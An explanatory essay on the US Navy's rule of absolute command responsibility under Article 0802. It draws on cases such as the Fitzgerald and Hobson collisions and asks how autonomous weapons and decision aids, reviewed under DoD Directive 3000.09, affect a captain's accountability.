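# Responsibility of Command in the US Navy and Whether Autonomous Systems Change It

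## What a Navy commanding officer answers for

Responsibility of command is the US Navy's rule that a commanding officer answers for everything the command does, including delegated work and anything subordinates do against orders. A commanding officer is the officer in charge of a ship, submarine, aircraft squadron or base. Sailors call a ship's commanding officer the captain, whatever his or her rank.

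The captain of a Navy ship answers for what happens to it because the ship is in the captain's charge. Any inquiry into who else was at fault is in addition to that. Most civilian managers are held to a milder standard. After an accident on a factory's night shift, for example, people usually ask what the director knew and did before they blame the director.

### The wording of Article 0802

The rule is in Article 0802 of Navy Regulations, which the Secretary of the Navy, the department's civilian head, issues for the Navy and the Marine Corps. The current edition dates from September 1990. Under the opening chapter of the Department of the Navy's *United States Navy Regulations* (1990), these regulations have the force of law on the duties and authority of officers, no other directive in the department may conflict with them, and every change needs the Secretary's approval. An admiral who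 thought Article 0802 too hard on captains could propose an amendment but could not soften it with a local instruction.

Older books and articles often cite the rule as 32 CFR 700.802, its former place in the Code of Federal Regulations. In March 2019, the Department of the Navy's *United States Navy Regulations and Official Records* (2019), a notice, removed the regulations from the Code on the ground that they do not apply to the public. The Code's online edition, the eCFR's *Title 32* (2026), no longer lists them. The rule continued in force as Article 0802.

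The main rule of Article 0802, near the start of chapter 8, *The Commanding Officer*, is in its first sentence: "The responsibility of the commanding officer for his or her command is absolute", with two exceptions. "Absolute" describes the extent of the duty. The captain answers for every part of the ship at all hours, and nobody else answers in the captain's place. The article lists no punishments and sets no standard of fault, so a captain can be responsible for a collision under it without having committed a crime.

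The article's second sentence makes the captain's authority "commensurate with his or her responsibility". This could mean that the captain may give whatever lawful orders the duty requires, or that the captain answers only for what he or she has the power to control. The wording favours the first reading. Nothing in the article reduces the captain's responsibility where the authority falls short, so a captain with a tired crew and a faulty radar is still responsible for the ship. But this strict rule seems fair in large part because the captain's authority matches the responsibility, and that match is weaker if the captain has to rely on something he or she cannot retrain, question or replace.

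The captain may, at his or her discretion and within the law, delegate authority to subordinates "for the execution of details", but doing so "shall in no way relieve" the captain of responsibility for the safety, well-being and efficiency of the entire command. Safety covers both the ship and the people in it. Well-being is the crew's health and general welfare, and efficiency is the command's fitness to do its job, which for a warship includes fighting. A captain can let a lieutenant decide when to turn the ship, for example, but the captain still answers to the Navy for the ship.

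The remaining paragraphs get less attention. Under one of them, a captain who departs from orders does so on his or her own responsibility and must immediately report it to the officer who gave them. The same paragraph specifically requires the captain to take all necessary action in self-defence of the command, so waiting for permission while a missile is on its way is not a safe choice. Other paragraphs make the captain responsible for using public money economically and require him or her to lead by personal example.

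The rule depends more on a person's post than on their rank. Article 0801 extends the chapter, where pertinent, to aircraft commanders, officers in charge of smaller units and whoever has the command duty that day. The Code of Federal Regulations' *The Commanding Officer* (2002), a copy of the chapter from before the removal, has a parallel provision for the masters of ships in the Military Sealift Command, the Navy's transport and supply organisation. A master's responsibility is also "absolute", and delegating does not remove it.

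### The exceptions

Article 0802 allows two exceptions to the captain's responsibility. The first applies when, and to the extent that, competent authority has relieved the captain. This is ordinarily a change of command, which the regulations prescribe in detail. The outgoing and incoming captains inspect the ship together. The outgoing captain points out its defects, hands over the unexecuted orders and the keys to the magazines, and lists in writing any condition that might harm safety or readiness. The incoming captain must state any disagreement with that list. Then the crew musters, each officer reads his or her orders aloud, and the incoming captain takes command. The outgoing captain keeps the ceremonial honours until departure but no longer has any authority.

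The second exception covers the few cases where the regulations provide otherwise, which concern moving the ship. In the Panama Canal, the canal's pilot has control of the ship's navigation and movement. When a ship enters a drydock under her own power, the captain is fully responsible until the leading end of the hull reaches the dock sill and the ship is "pointed fair" for entering. The docking officer then has charge. On the way out, the captain resumes charge when the last of the hull clears the sill. If a naval shipyard moves a ship that is not under her own power, the yard's commanding officer answers for any damage.

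An ordinary harbour pilot knows the channel far better than the captain does, and the captain may well follow all of the pilot's advice. Yet under the regulations a pilot is "merely an adviser", and the captain answers for the grounding. So responsibility does not shift merely because the person who made the choice knew more than the captain. It shifts in the canal and the drydock because the regulations assign it to someone else (in a private yard, a contractor). They make no such exception for the captain's own crew or equipment.

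### Three words that people mix up

Authority is the power to give orders and make decisions, and a captain can delegate it. Responsibility, in the sense used in Article 0802, is the duty for the command, which the captain keeps even after delegating authority. Accountability is having to explain one's conduct and bear the consequences, from a reprimand to a court-martial. In *The Culture of Command*, which she wrote as a Navy lawyer at the Naval War College, Pyle (2019) summarizes the traditional view that commanders delegate authority to subordinates but not accountability.

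If a junior officer mishandles the ship, both the officer and the captain can face a court-martial for it. Holding one accountable does not make the other less accountable, so when a captain delegates a task to another person, the Navy normally has two people to question instead of one.

Responsibility of command is a Navy rule that covers everything from a grounding to a shortage in the accounts. It differs from command responsibility, a doctrine of international criminal law under which a commander can be guilty of war crimes that subordinates committed and he or she failed to prevent or punish. The two phrases are easy to confuse. Pyle distinguishes them in a footnote, but her abstract uses "absolute command responsibility" to mean the Navy's rule.

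Pyle also says that the Navy's sense of this responsibility is the most absolute of any US service. But the Army's written policy, which she quotes, makes commanders "responsible for everything their command does or fails to do", which seems to cover everything a Navy captain answers for. If the Navy is stricter, the difference must be in how it treats captains after something goes wrong.

### The statute and the letter

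Congress also requires commanding officers and others in authority in the naval service to show "a good example of virtue, honor, patriotism, and subordination" (10 U.S.C. § 8167). They must be vigilant in inspecting the conduct of everyone under their command, suppress "dissolute and immoral practices", correct those guilty of them, and safeguard the morale, physical well-being and general welfare of their people. Lawyers call this the requirement of exemplary conduct. The section was numbered 5947 until February 2019, and much of the literature, including Pyle's paper, uses the old number.

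Article 0802 makes the captain answerable for the state of the command, however it came about, while the statute requires the captain to set an example, inspect and correct. The statute also assumes throughout that the captain commands people, since only a person can follow an example or be guilty of an immoral practice.

Each new captain also signs the Charge of Command, a letter from the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer. The U.S. Navy's *CNO Charge of Command* describes it as a guiding statement of expectations and responsibilities for officers entrusted with command. The Navy's publication page, *Charge of Command* (2025), dates the latest version, by Admiral Daryl Caudle, to 31 October 2025. The prospective captain signs to confirm having read and understood the letter, and the captain's immediate superior countersigns.

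In the U.S. Navy's *The Charge of Command*, Caudle tells the new captain, "You are now the single accountable officer for everything in your unit." He calls the captain an "accountable risk owner" and warns that commanders seldom eliminate risk. They usually transfer it "downward to the deckplate", to junior sailors who have less context for judging it. He also warns against a "zero-defect mindset" because it breeds fear and paralysis. Answering for everything gives an officer an obvious reason to avoid risk, but Caudle wants commanders to take disciplined risks anyway.

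Caudle's letter reads more like exhortation than law. Admiral Lisa Franchetti's October 2024 version, the U.S. Navy's *Charge of Command* (2024), cited Navy Regulations and the exemplary-conduct statute, though it used the statute's old number more than five years after the number changed. Caudle's letter cites neither. Its practical use may be that a captain who has signed it can hardly claim later not to have known the terms of the job.

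### Ships beyond the horizon

Navy Regulations give their origin as the rules that the Continental Congress enacted for its new navy on 28 November 1775. Pyle traces the tradition of responsibility to the conditions of that age, when a captain sailed over the horizon with mission orders and fought far from higher authority. Nobody ashore could watch the ship or correct a mistake in time. The government had to trust one person on the spot to handle situations that written orders did not cover, and it could judge that person only by the results.

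Most captains can now communicate with a superior by radio or satellite, but the Navy has kept the rule, so distance explains how the rule began better than why the Navy still has it.

### Who acts for the captain

No captain can stay awake for a whole deployment, so other officers exercise the captain's authority for most of the day.

The executive officer is second in command. Under Article 0806, the captain normally issues orders about the ship's duties through the executive officer, and official communications from the crew normally reach the captain the same way. If the captain is absent, the captain's duties pass to the executive officer, and if both are absent, to the next officer in rank who is eligible to command. An officer can also serve for a day as command duty officer, filling in for an absent captain, but may not change the ship's organisation.

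The officer of the deck runs the ship and its navigation on the captain's behalf while on watch. The tactical action officer directs the ship's sensors and weapons from the combat information centre, where the crew brings together radar, sonar and other reports. The captain can authorise this officer to fire in the captain's absence, because an incoming missile may hit before anyone can wake the captain.

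The collision of the destroyer USS Fitzgerald shows how this arrangement can fail. Early on 17 June 2017, the destroyer was crossing shipping lanes near Japan. The captain and the executive officer had gone to bed. The officer of the deck and a junior colleague discussed whether they had to manoeuvre for a merchant ship, the ACX Crystal, and decided to hold course, partly because they had misidentified the ship. As Pyle recounts from the Navy's report, the officer of the deck did not sound the danger signal or call the captain, though Navy procedure required the call. The two officers saw the danger about a minute before the ships collided. Seven sailors died, and the Navy relieved the captain, who had made none of these decisions.

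### What counts as a machine decision

That account involves only people, but machines already do part of the same work. The terms for these machines cause confusion because engineers and policymakers classify them by different criteria.

An automatic system gives a set response to a set trigger, as a thermostat does. Pyle contrasts these preprogrammed responses with machine learning, where the result depends on the data and training the machine has received. Both descriptions are about how the machine works internally.

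The other terms come from Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, and they turn on what the human operator does. As the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets them out, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous one that a human watches and can halt. (People also speak of a human "in", "out of" and "on" the loop, for semi-autonomous, autonomous and operator-supervised weapons respectively.)

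Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on whether it selects its own targets, not on how sophisticated it is. A gun that follows simple fixed rules is autonomous if it picks its own target, while a guided missile with an advanced seeker is semi-autonomous if a sailor picked the target. "Automatic" and "autonomous" are therefore not degrees on a single scale, and the same weapon can be both.

Captains meet machines of this sort at sea in roughly three forms: weapons with automatic modes, unmanned vessels and decision aids. The Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for last-ditch defence, is a weapon with an automatic mode. In that mode it finds, tracks and fires on incoming missiles while an operator stands ready to stop it, which makes it operator-supervised. Unmanned vessels are surface or underwater craft that can operate with nobody aboard, by remote control or by their own software. The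 Navy has used one, the trimaran Sea Hunter, to test long voyages without a crew. Decision aids recommend or calculate and leave the act to a person. A simple example is the automatic radar plotting aid on a ship's bridge, which computes how close another vessel will pass, and when.

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems and excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover a plotting aid that misleads a watch officer or an unarmed vessel that runs down a fishing boat. Article 0802 covers both cases because it applies to the whole command, regardless of what went wrong. Other parts of chapter 8 are harder to apply to machines. Article 0805, for example, forbids anyone to leave a ship "without an organized force" able to act in an emergency, and its drafters surely had sailors in mind.

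Pyle retells the Fitzgerald collision with a machine in the officer's place. The captain, as regulations allow, leaves an automated driving system engaged and goes below. The system misidentifies the Crystal and holds course. Pyle thinks the captain should answer for this, as in the real case. Her main reason is that a programmed system is more predictable than a tired or careless officer, so the case for holding the captain responsible is even stronger. This argument depends on the captain being able to predict what the system will do, and in her own example the captain did not foresee the error.

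She also quotes an opponent, the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who argues that an autonomous machine is not analogous to a soldier because it is outside the relationship of authority and obedience that makes up a chain of command. He is writing about command responsibility, the war-crimes doctrine. The Navy's rule might still hold despite his objection, since a captain already answers for equipment outside that relationship, such as boilers and anchors. But an officer used to decide whether to give way to another ship, and the captain had trained that officer and the Navy could question him or her afterwards. Does the captain's duty change if a machine makes that decision instead?

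## Why the duty is so strict

Pyle's answer is no. She thinks the duties of command rest on the just use of force and the protection of those who serve, and that a captain is bound by both no matter who or what made the decision. Naval officers usually add two practical reasons: crews trust only leaders who answer for what they do, and a captain who must answer for everything has a strong motive to train and check. The four reasons differ in how much they justify, and none by itself easily justifies the "absolute" responsibility of Article 0802. Anyone who wants to extend the rule to machines needs to know how much each one justifies.

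### Killing on the state's behalf

In peacetime a person may kill only in extreme cases, to stop an imminent and unlawful threat of death or serious injury. *Contemplating the true nature of the notion of “responsibility” in responsible command* (Corn, 2014) explains that war removes two parts of that rule. A combatant may attack an enemy combatant who is threatening nobody at that moment, and need not try nonlethal means first. Often a superior picks the target, and the subordinate has a duty to fire.

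The state has therefore given ordinary people permission, and sometimes an obligation, to do what would otherwise be murder. That is tolerable only if the killing serves the state's purposes and not the private ones of whoever holds the weapon, and the commander's job is to ensure that it does. In *Yamashita, Medina, and Beyond* (2000), the Army lawyer Michael Smidt describes this job as a stewardship. He writes that commanders have more control over their people than any civilian employer has, and that they also have charge of the unit's "tremendously awesome destructive capabilities". Everyone else has to rely on commanders to control both.

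One of Smidt's examples is a Canadian airborne regiment that went to Somalia in December 1992 to protect food deliveries. Hungry Somalis kept slipping into the camp at night to steal. An officer ordered soldiers to "abuse" any intruders they caught, and two soldiers later tortured one to death over three hours while others heard him cry for help. The officer afterwards said he had only meant for them to rough people up. Smidt does not prove that the order caused the killing, but soldiers could easily have taken it as permission.

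The laws of war also require someone to be in charge. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907 (Article 1) and the Third Geneva Convention of 1949 (Article 4), militias and volunteer corps must be "commanded by a person responsible for his subordinates" to have lawful status. Lawyers generally assume that regular forces already meet this condition. Pyle attributes the phrase to the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians, but it appears in the Third, which covers prisoners of war. The US Supreme Court gave a reason for requiring control in the 1946 case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. According to an extract in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Court reasoned that troops whom no commander restrains would "almost certainly" break the laws of war. The case concerned command responsibility, the war-crimes doctrine, but the point about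 unrestrained troops applies to any armed force.

This is a good argument for having an identifiable person who controls the use of force and answers for it. It doesn't show that the person should answer for force he or she could not have controlled. Smidt himself thinks it would be "manifestly unfair" to punish a commander for crimes the commander had no ability to prevent. The argument also doesn't obviously cover a grounding or a shortage in the accounts. It applies better to groundings if the ship itself counts among the dangerous things in the captain's care. Pyle quotes a 1979 decision in which the Court of Military Appeals defended punishing service members for deaths from simple negligence, because they constantly handle weapons, aircraft and vehicles that can kill bystanders. A destroyer in a shipping lane can also kill bystanders, even with its guns unloaded.

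### One shot near a fishing fleet

Controlling force takes judgement as well as obedience to the rules. Pyle turns to just-war theory, the long tradition of argument about when and how people may fight, for the moral side of that judgement. Distinction is the requirement to attack only combatants, military objectives, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality rules out harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the military gain. Right intention means fighting with a proper view of one's role and of the enemy, and wishing to limit the effects of combat even on the enemy. The tradition mostly applied right intention to the decision to go to war, but Pyle thinks it also applies to conduct in war. The principle of double effect covers acts that will foreseeably have one good result and one bad one.

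Suppose a destroyer is passing through a strait in wartime when a fast boat comes out of a group of fishing boats and heads straight for it. The crew thinks the boat is carrying explosives. If the captain fires, fragments may hit the fishermen on either side. Distinction comes first, because if the boat is only a fisherman hurrying home, the captain may not fire on it at all. If it is an attacker, the captain still has to get through the five conditions of double effect that Pyle lists:

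1. The bad effect is not the purpose. The captain wants to stop the boat. A captain who also hoped to frighten the fishermen out of the strait by hitting a few of them would fail here.
2. The bad effect is unavoidable. If the destroyer can turn away, or if a flare and a radio warning would still leave time to shoot, the captain should try those first.
3. The captain works to reduce it. The crew might use a weapon that scatters fewer fragments, or wait a few seconds until the boat is clear of its neighbours.
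4. The harm is not out of proportion to the good. Risking two fishermen's lives to save a ship with 300 people aboard may be acceptable. Risking them to stop one man with a rifle probably isn't.
5. The good effect is significant to the war effort. Saving the destroyer is. Sinking a boat that has already given up and turned for home would be hard to defend.

The conditions interfere with each other. The longer the captain spends on warnings, the clearer it becomes that the shot is unavoidable, but the closer the explosives get to the crew. Different people also hold different facts. A lookout knows where the fishing boats are, a gunner knows what the gun will do to them, and an admiral ashore may know best how much the passage matters. The captain, or an officer the captain has authorised to fire, has to put all this together in about a minute.

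Much of the answer also depends on the captain's earlier choices. A captain who had kept the ship further from the fishing fleet, or had drilled the crew in giving warnings, might have had an alternative to firing. It therefore makes little sense to limit the captain's responsibility to the moment of the shot, so the first argument partly supports a rule as broad as the Navy's.

If all five conditions hold and two fishermen die, the captain has done nothing wrong by this standard. But Filler, taking the idea from the philosopher Michael Walzer, says in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that even a justified decision to harm people leaves a "moral remainder" that the person who made it has to bear. If so, someone can owe an answer for a death without being guilty of it.

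### People who cannot leave

Commanders owe their sailors protection in return for the freedom and some of the independence of mind that sailors give up. Unlike a factory worker, who can resign if the manager seems dangerous, a sailor cannot leave at sea. Sailors may have volunteered for the Navy, but they did not choose their captain, and they commit an offence if they disobey a lawful order. Smidt observes that soldiers in combat also learn to set aside part of their own sense of danger, and even of right and wrong, so the leader often becomes their "surrogate conscience".

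The protection is partly physical, but Corn argues that it is also moral, because commanders order decent people to kill and those people have to live with it for decades. He quotes James McDonough, who led an infantry platoon in Vietnam and saw it as his duty to keep his men civilised while making them kill. On this view, the laws of war protect the person firing as well as the person in the line of fire. The sailor at the gun in the strait has no time to work through five conditions and must trust that the captain has. If the captain was wrong, the sailor may remember the dead fishermen for life, even though the captain made the decision.

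Even so, the crew's safety does not come first. Corn repeats the order of priority that the US Army teaches its leaders: mission, men, equipment. A captain may order sailors into a burning compartment to save the ship, but owes them a good enough reason for the danger and as much care as the task allows.

Even so, a duty of care is less strict than absolute responsibility. A patient under anaesthetic is as helpless as a sailor, yet people don't blame the surgeon for a death that careful surgery could not have prevented. The crew's dependence does support the rule that delegating does not relieve the captain of responsibility. Sailors asleep below decks have no say in who has the watch, and if the captain could pass the duty of care on to the watch officer, the one person with authority over the whole ship would no longer owe them that duty.

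### The loss of the Hobson

The classic statement of the trust argument followed a collision in the Atlantic. Michael Junge, a Navy officer who taught leadership and ethics at the Naval War College, reconstructs the collision in The Strategy Bridge's *A Tradition Older*. On the night of 26 April 1952, the aircraft carrier USS Wasp was sailing towards the Mediterranean with two destroyers, all three without running lights. Shortly after ten o'clock, the carrier's crew announced a change of course to recover its aircraft. One of the destroyers, USS Hobson, was a mile and a half from the carrier and had to move to within half a mile.

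The Hobson's captain, Lieutenant Commander William Tierney, had been in command for five weeks and was on his seventh day at sea with the ship. His officer of the deck recommended one manoeuvre, but Tierney preferred another and took control of the ship's movements himself. At the end he turned left across the bow of the carrier Wasp. The Wasp's captain ordered emergency full astern, but about a minute after Tierney's turn the carrier cut the Hobson in half. Both halves sank within five minutes. Of the 237 people aboard, 176 died, including Tierney. A court of inquiry found him solely at fault, though it never established why he had turned left.

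Before the court had finished, the *Wall Street Journal* published an unsigned editorial called "Hobson's Choice", a phrase that means having no real choice. Its main author was almost certainly Vermont Royster, who had commanded a destroyer escort in the Second World War. He wrote that accountability at sea is "not for the intentions but for the deed". He admitted that this was cruel to good and well-intentioned men, but thought the alternative was worse, because "men will not long trust leaders who feel themselves beyond accountability". He warned that without trust, order breaks down and ships become derelicts.

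Naval officers have quoted the editorial ever since. Admiral James Watkins, then Chief of Naval Operations, drew on it in Sea History (1983) and added that the military insists on accountability out of respect for its members. He thought leaders get the full service of their subordinates in return.

These claims are plausible, but Royster and Watkins give no evidence for them. The Hobson is also an easy case for Royster because the captain made the fatal turn himself, against advice. A crew would have good reason to distrust a captain who did that and faced no consequences. It is much less clear that sailors lose faith in a captain who keeps the job after a subordinate ignored orders while the captain was asleep. They may lose more faith in the Navy if it fires that captain.

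Trust also depends on who else is held accountable. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Hobson's Revenge* (2019), a blogger who signs as the Salty Millennial argues that Royster was comparing the Navy with a lax American society that no longer exists. Civilians have since become much quicker to hold people accountable, the blogger writes, while some officers and sailors use the uniform to avoid scrutiny. The Navy therefore risks holding neither individuals nor the wider system accountable. The blogger is objecting to an uneven standard, which does not refute Royster's basic point about trust.

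### Looking in the storage cabinets

At the end of July 2008 the Navy removed the captain and executive officer of the aircraft carrier USS George Washington from their posts after a fire that did more than $70 million of damage. Press reports mentioned badly stowed flammable material and smoking in unauthorised areas. In Conservative Wahoo's blog post *Accountability, Navy Style* (2008), a former ship's captain welcomed the decision and predicted that every other captain in the fleet would now carefully check the storage cabinets in the engineering spaces.

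The duty is meant to solve the problem economists call moral hazard, which *(Moral) Hazards to Navigation at Sea* (Hodges, 2019) explains as the tendency of people who are free of responsibility for their choices to think less about the consequences. A strict rule deals with this better than a lenient one because, if captains answered only for what they knew, a captain who never opened the cabinets would have an excuse, and looking less would make it stronger. Article 0802 removes that advantage. It also spares a superior who was hundreds of miles away from having to prove what the captain knew on a particular night.

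The rule can even cover a captain's manner. Hodges recounts that after USS Antietam ran aground in Yokosuka harbour, investigators held the captain responsible because his demeanour had discouraged the crew from telling him things that might have prevented the grounding. No written order was at fault. A captain who knows the Navy will consider demeanour has a reason to be approachable.

Most of the evidence that fear of dismissal works this way comes from former captains' accounts of themselves. One of them, commenting anonymously on the Conservative Wahoo post, recalled that he felt free to do what he thought right because any command could be his last job in the Navy. Others presumably react by hiding problems or avoiding risk, which Admiral Caudle warns against in the Charge of Command. The threat can improve only what a captain can influence. If no amount of training or checking would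 have prevented an accident, other captains can't learn what to do or avoid from the firing.

Hodges also thinks the argument applies to admirals. He was replying to another naval writer, Bryan McGrath, who feared that blurring the line between a captain's responsibility and that of superiors would weaken the Navy. Hodges agrees that captains must answer for their ships. But he writes that for more than a decade before the 2017 collisions, senior officers had underfunded crews, training and maintenance while the ships' workload grew. If only captains answer for the results, the people who set the budgets escape the consequences that the rule imposes on captains. Hodges thinks the Navy can blame both captains and their superiors, just as it holds a captain and a junior officer to account for the same mistake.

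### Bad luck and other people's disobedience

In the comments on the Conservative Wahoo post, a reader who had held command outside the Navy made the main objection to such a strict duty. No commander can be everywhere at all hours, he wrote, and commanders inherit officers whom somebody else chose. He thought a commander's survival depended on luck rather than ability, because a good career ends if those officers don't take their work seriously and the commander fails to notice in time.

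Philosophers call it moral luck when people judge one another partly by results that nobody involved could control. Imagine two Navy captains who train their officers equally well and leave identical instructions to wake them if another ship comes close. While each captain sleeps, a merchant ship approaches and the officer on watch disobeys the instructions. In one case the merchant ship passes 200 yards astern, and the Navy captain may never hear of it. In the other the ships collide, as happened to the Fitzgerald, and the Navy captain loses command.

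The blogger replied that captains make their own luck, and told a story from his time in command. He was entering Norfolk with a large tanker coming the other way and a Coast Guard vessel working on a buoy just ahead. He and his officer of the deck thought they had enough room, but his navigator disagreed and finally yelled at him to come left. He did, and afterwards praised her in front of the whole bridge team. He pointed out that she would have kept quiet on a ship where everyone thought the captain was infallible.

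That is fair, but it shows only that a captain can improve the odds. He still felt "very, very lucky" that night, and the anonymous former captain wrote that very few commanding officers get through without a close call or two. So captains who lose their ships have often done much the same as those who keep them.

A better reply distinguishes answering for an event from being guilty of it. Junge defines accountability more narrowly than the Navy does, as having to explain what happened, and culpability as deserving blame. He thinks the Navy is wrong to call its punishments "accountability actions", because by his definition the accounting ends once the facts are known. If he is right, making the unlucky captain explain is not unjust, because explaining is not a penalty.

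Royster later made much the same point. In The Strategy Bridge's *Accountability in the U.S. Navy*, Junge cites a column that Royster wrote in January 1969 about USS Pueblo, an intelligence ship that North Korea had captured a year earlier. Newspapers and members of Congress were calling it cruel to bring her captain, Commander Lloyd Bucher, before a court of inquiry. Royster answered that an accounting "can absolve as well as condemn", and that it lets others judge "and perhaps learn". Without a public hearing, he argued, Americans would never have discovered that officials higher up had sent an ill-prepared ship on an impossible mission. Royster had faced an inquiry himself after his patrol boat hit the Miami Beach causeway during the war. It found a mechanical failure and cleared him.

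The Navy can learn from questioning even a blameless captain, who knows things that the next captain needs to know. Aiming to learn also eases the problem of luck. A collision is a good reason to open an inquiry, because it shows that something went wrong, but it need not decide the verdict. Seaquist, a former captain, says in *Embracing Accountability* that accountability concerns the judgement behind an action more than the action itself. On that approach, the Navy would judge both sleeping captains the same way if it had heard about both.

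The Navy may not work this way in practice. Junge counted almost twenty collisions and half a dozen groundings in the eight years before 2019, and the Navy held no public hearing into any of them. It ran many of the investigations in anticipation of lawsuits, which exempted them from mandatory release. One retired captain, John Cordle, believes his report on an earlier collision, between USS Porter and an oil tanker, might have prevented the Fitzgerald's if it had been circulated.

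Separating explanation from punishment can also fail. In September 2013 a helicopter accident aboard Commander Jana Vavasseur's ship killed two pilots. The investigators found no fault with her, and five senior officers who reviewed their report agreed. The last reviewer accepted that her ship-handling had always been "within the envelope", but wrote that he expected more of his captains than staying inside the written limits. The Navy took no formal action against her, but it struck her name from the promotion list and canceled her next command at sea. Filler maintains that the Navy does not punish captains for every failure, and removes them when they have failed to build a crew that acts responsibly without constant supervision. That standard would be fair, but nobody seems to have accused Vavasseur of failing to meet it.

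## Deciding what to hand to a watch officer or a machine

Filler's standard, that captains should build crews who act responsibly without constant supervision, makes most sense for work the captain chose to hand over. A captain can teach and watch an officer for months before letting that officer run the ship at night, and can still refuse. The captain has much less say over a weapon that picks its own targets, because officials and engineers ashore test and approve it long before it reaches the ship.

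### Qualifying an officer of the deck

New officers join a ship with some classroom and simulator training, but they cannot take charge of the bridge until the captain qualifies them. Each works through a Personnel Qualification Standard, a Navy workbook that lists what a person must know and be able to do on a particular watch. Someone who already holds the qualification signs each item after the officer explains it or does it correctly. The officer also stands watches under instruction, starting in junior posts, often with the captain sitting a few feet away.

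The candidate then takes an oral examination before a board of the ship's senior officers, usually including the captain. Some questions test memory, such as which lights a trawler shows at night. Others describe trouble the candidate has probably never met, such as a steering failure in a narrow channel with a tanker close behind. The board can change the facts halfway through and ask why the candidate chose one action over another. It also learns a good deal from when the candidate decides to call the captain.

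Once satisfied with a candidate, the captain signs a letter designating the candidate an officer of the deck. The senior watch officer normally drafts the watchbill, the roster of who stands which watch, and the captain approves it. A newly qualified officer can therefore stand watch on a quiet afternoon in open ocean, while a more experienced officer takes the busy strait. A captain who later loses confidence in an officer can withdraw the qualification and put the officer back under instruction.

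Captains sometimes qualify watch officers too easily. In early 2018, after the Fitzgerald collision and another fatal one the previous summer, the Navy tested 164 junior officers whose captains had already qualified them as officers of the deck. It had no concerns about 27 of them, some concerns about 108 and significant concerns about 29. It still seems fair to hold a captain responsible for qualifying a weak officer, because the captain had the means to discover the weakness and can correct the mistake the next day.

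### Three signatures in Washington

Autonomous weapon systems are qualified ashore, under U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, first issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. The latest public version is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023).

If the Navy wants an armed unmanned boat that patrols around a destroyer and picks its own targets, three officials must approve it before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the US military. They must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and that the boat will complete its attacks within the time and area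 its commander intended, or else break off or get more input from an operator. By then, lawyers must have done a preliminary review, and the developers must have a plan for realistic tests.

Engineers then build the boat and test it. They must test both hardware and software, include an adversary who takes countermeasures, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. The boat needs a second senior review before the Navy can put it into service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research. This time the officials check results. For example, trained operators must find the controls easy to understand, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the boat quickly if it misbehaves. The lawyers must also have finished their review under all applicable law, particularly the law of war.

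That review concerns the weapon, and a crew can still use a lawful weapon unlawfully. Lawyers in Washington can study how the boat distinguishes a warship from a trawler, but they cannot settle in advance whether it should fire on a particular speedboat with fishermen on either side.

Much of what a destroyer carries today does not need the senior review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, as well as operator-supervised systems that defend a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, provided those systems select "materiel targets", meaning equipment such as missiles. Phalanx in its automatic mode fits the second category. It still needs legal review, testing and trained operators, but not approval from three senior officials. The exemption depends on the intended use, however, and probably would not cover a captain who let an automatic gun choose its own targets among speedboats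 with people aboard.

An approved weapon also needs a new review if the Navy substantially changes its algorithms, mission, targets or operating environment, so that it no longer matches what the officials approved. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but the directive still requires a separate legal review.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

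The directive's best-known requirement is that a weapon's design must let the people in charge of it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The phrase cannot require a human to approve every shot, though people often assume it does, because the same directive sets out how to get approval for weapons that pick their own targets.

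Some vagueness is probably unavoidable. Against a missile a few seconds away, a captain may exercise enough judgement by deciding when to turn on the automatic mode and what limits to set. The fast boat in the strait is a harder case, because it became clear only in the last minute whether a warning would still leave time to shoot and how close the neighbouring boats were. A captain who hands the decision to shoot to a machine is deciding how to treat every boat before seeing any of them.

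The requirement is also mainly about design. The department must design weapons to allow for human judgement, which somebody on the ship then has to exercise. The directive requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to use "appropriate care" and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Its list of responsibilities runs from under secretaries down to combatant commanders, the senior officers who run operations in a region. It gives the captain of a ship no separate role in approvals.

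Captains also have little influence over how many mistakes are acceptable. In its directive, the U.S. Department of Defense explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". That is sensible, since any weapon that fires can hit the wrong target. But the directive gives no number, so officials ashore decide what is acceptable for each weapon, and a captain then answers for mistakes that fall within that limit.

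The 2023 revision changed little of this. The official article *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) described the directive's core as unchanged. Breaking Defense reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the reviews, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

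### Pressure to approve faster

There is less public evidence about how well the Pentagon follows its own AI policies. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, reviewed ten of more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten help identify targets, and others process surveillance or support tactical decisions. Officials on four projects told the GAO that their requirements did not align with the department's six "responsible AI" tenets. Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

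The review's ten projects, some at an early stage, don't show how the other 300 are doing. The tenets also come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that a memo is not a department instruction. But a captain would rely on monitoring after deployment to learn that the same system had gone wrong on another ship. Softer guidance like the tenets also matters more for machines that Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover, such as a collision-avoidance aid. As of February, the Pentagon division that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

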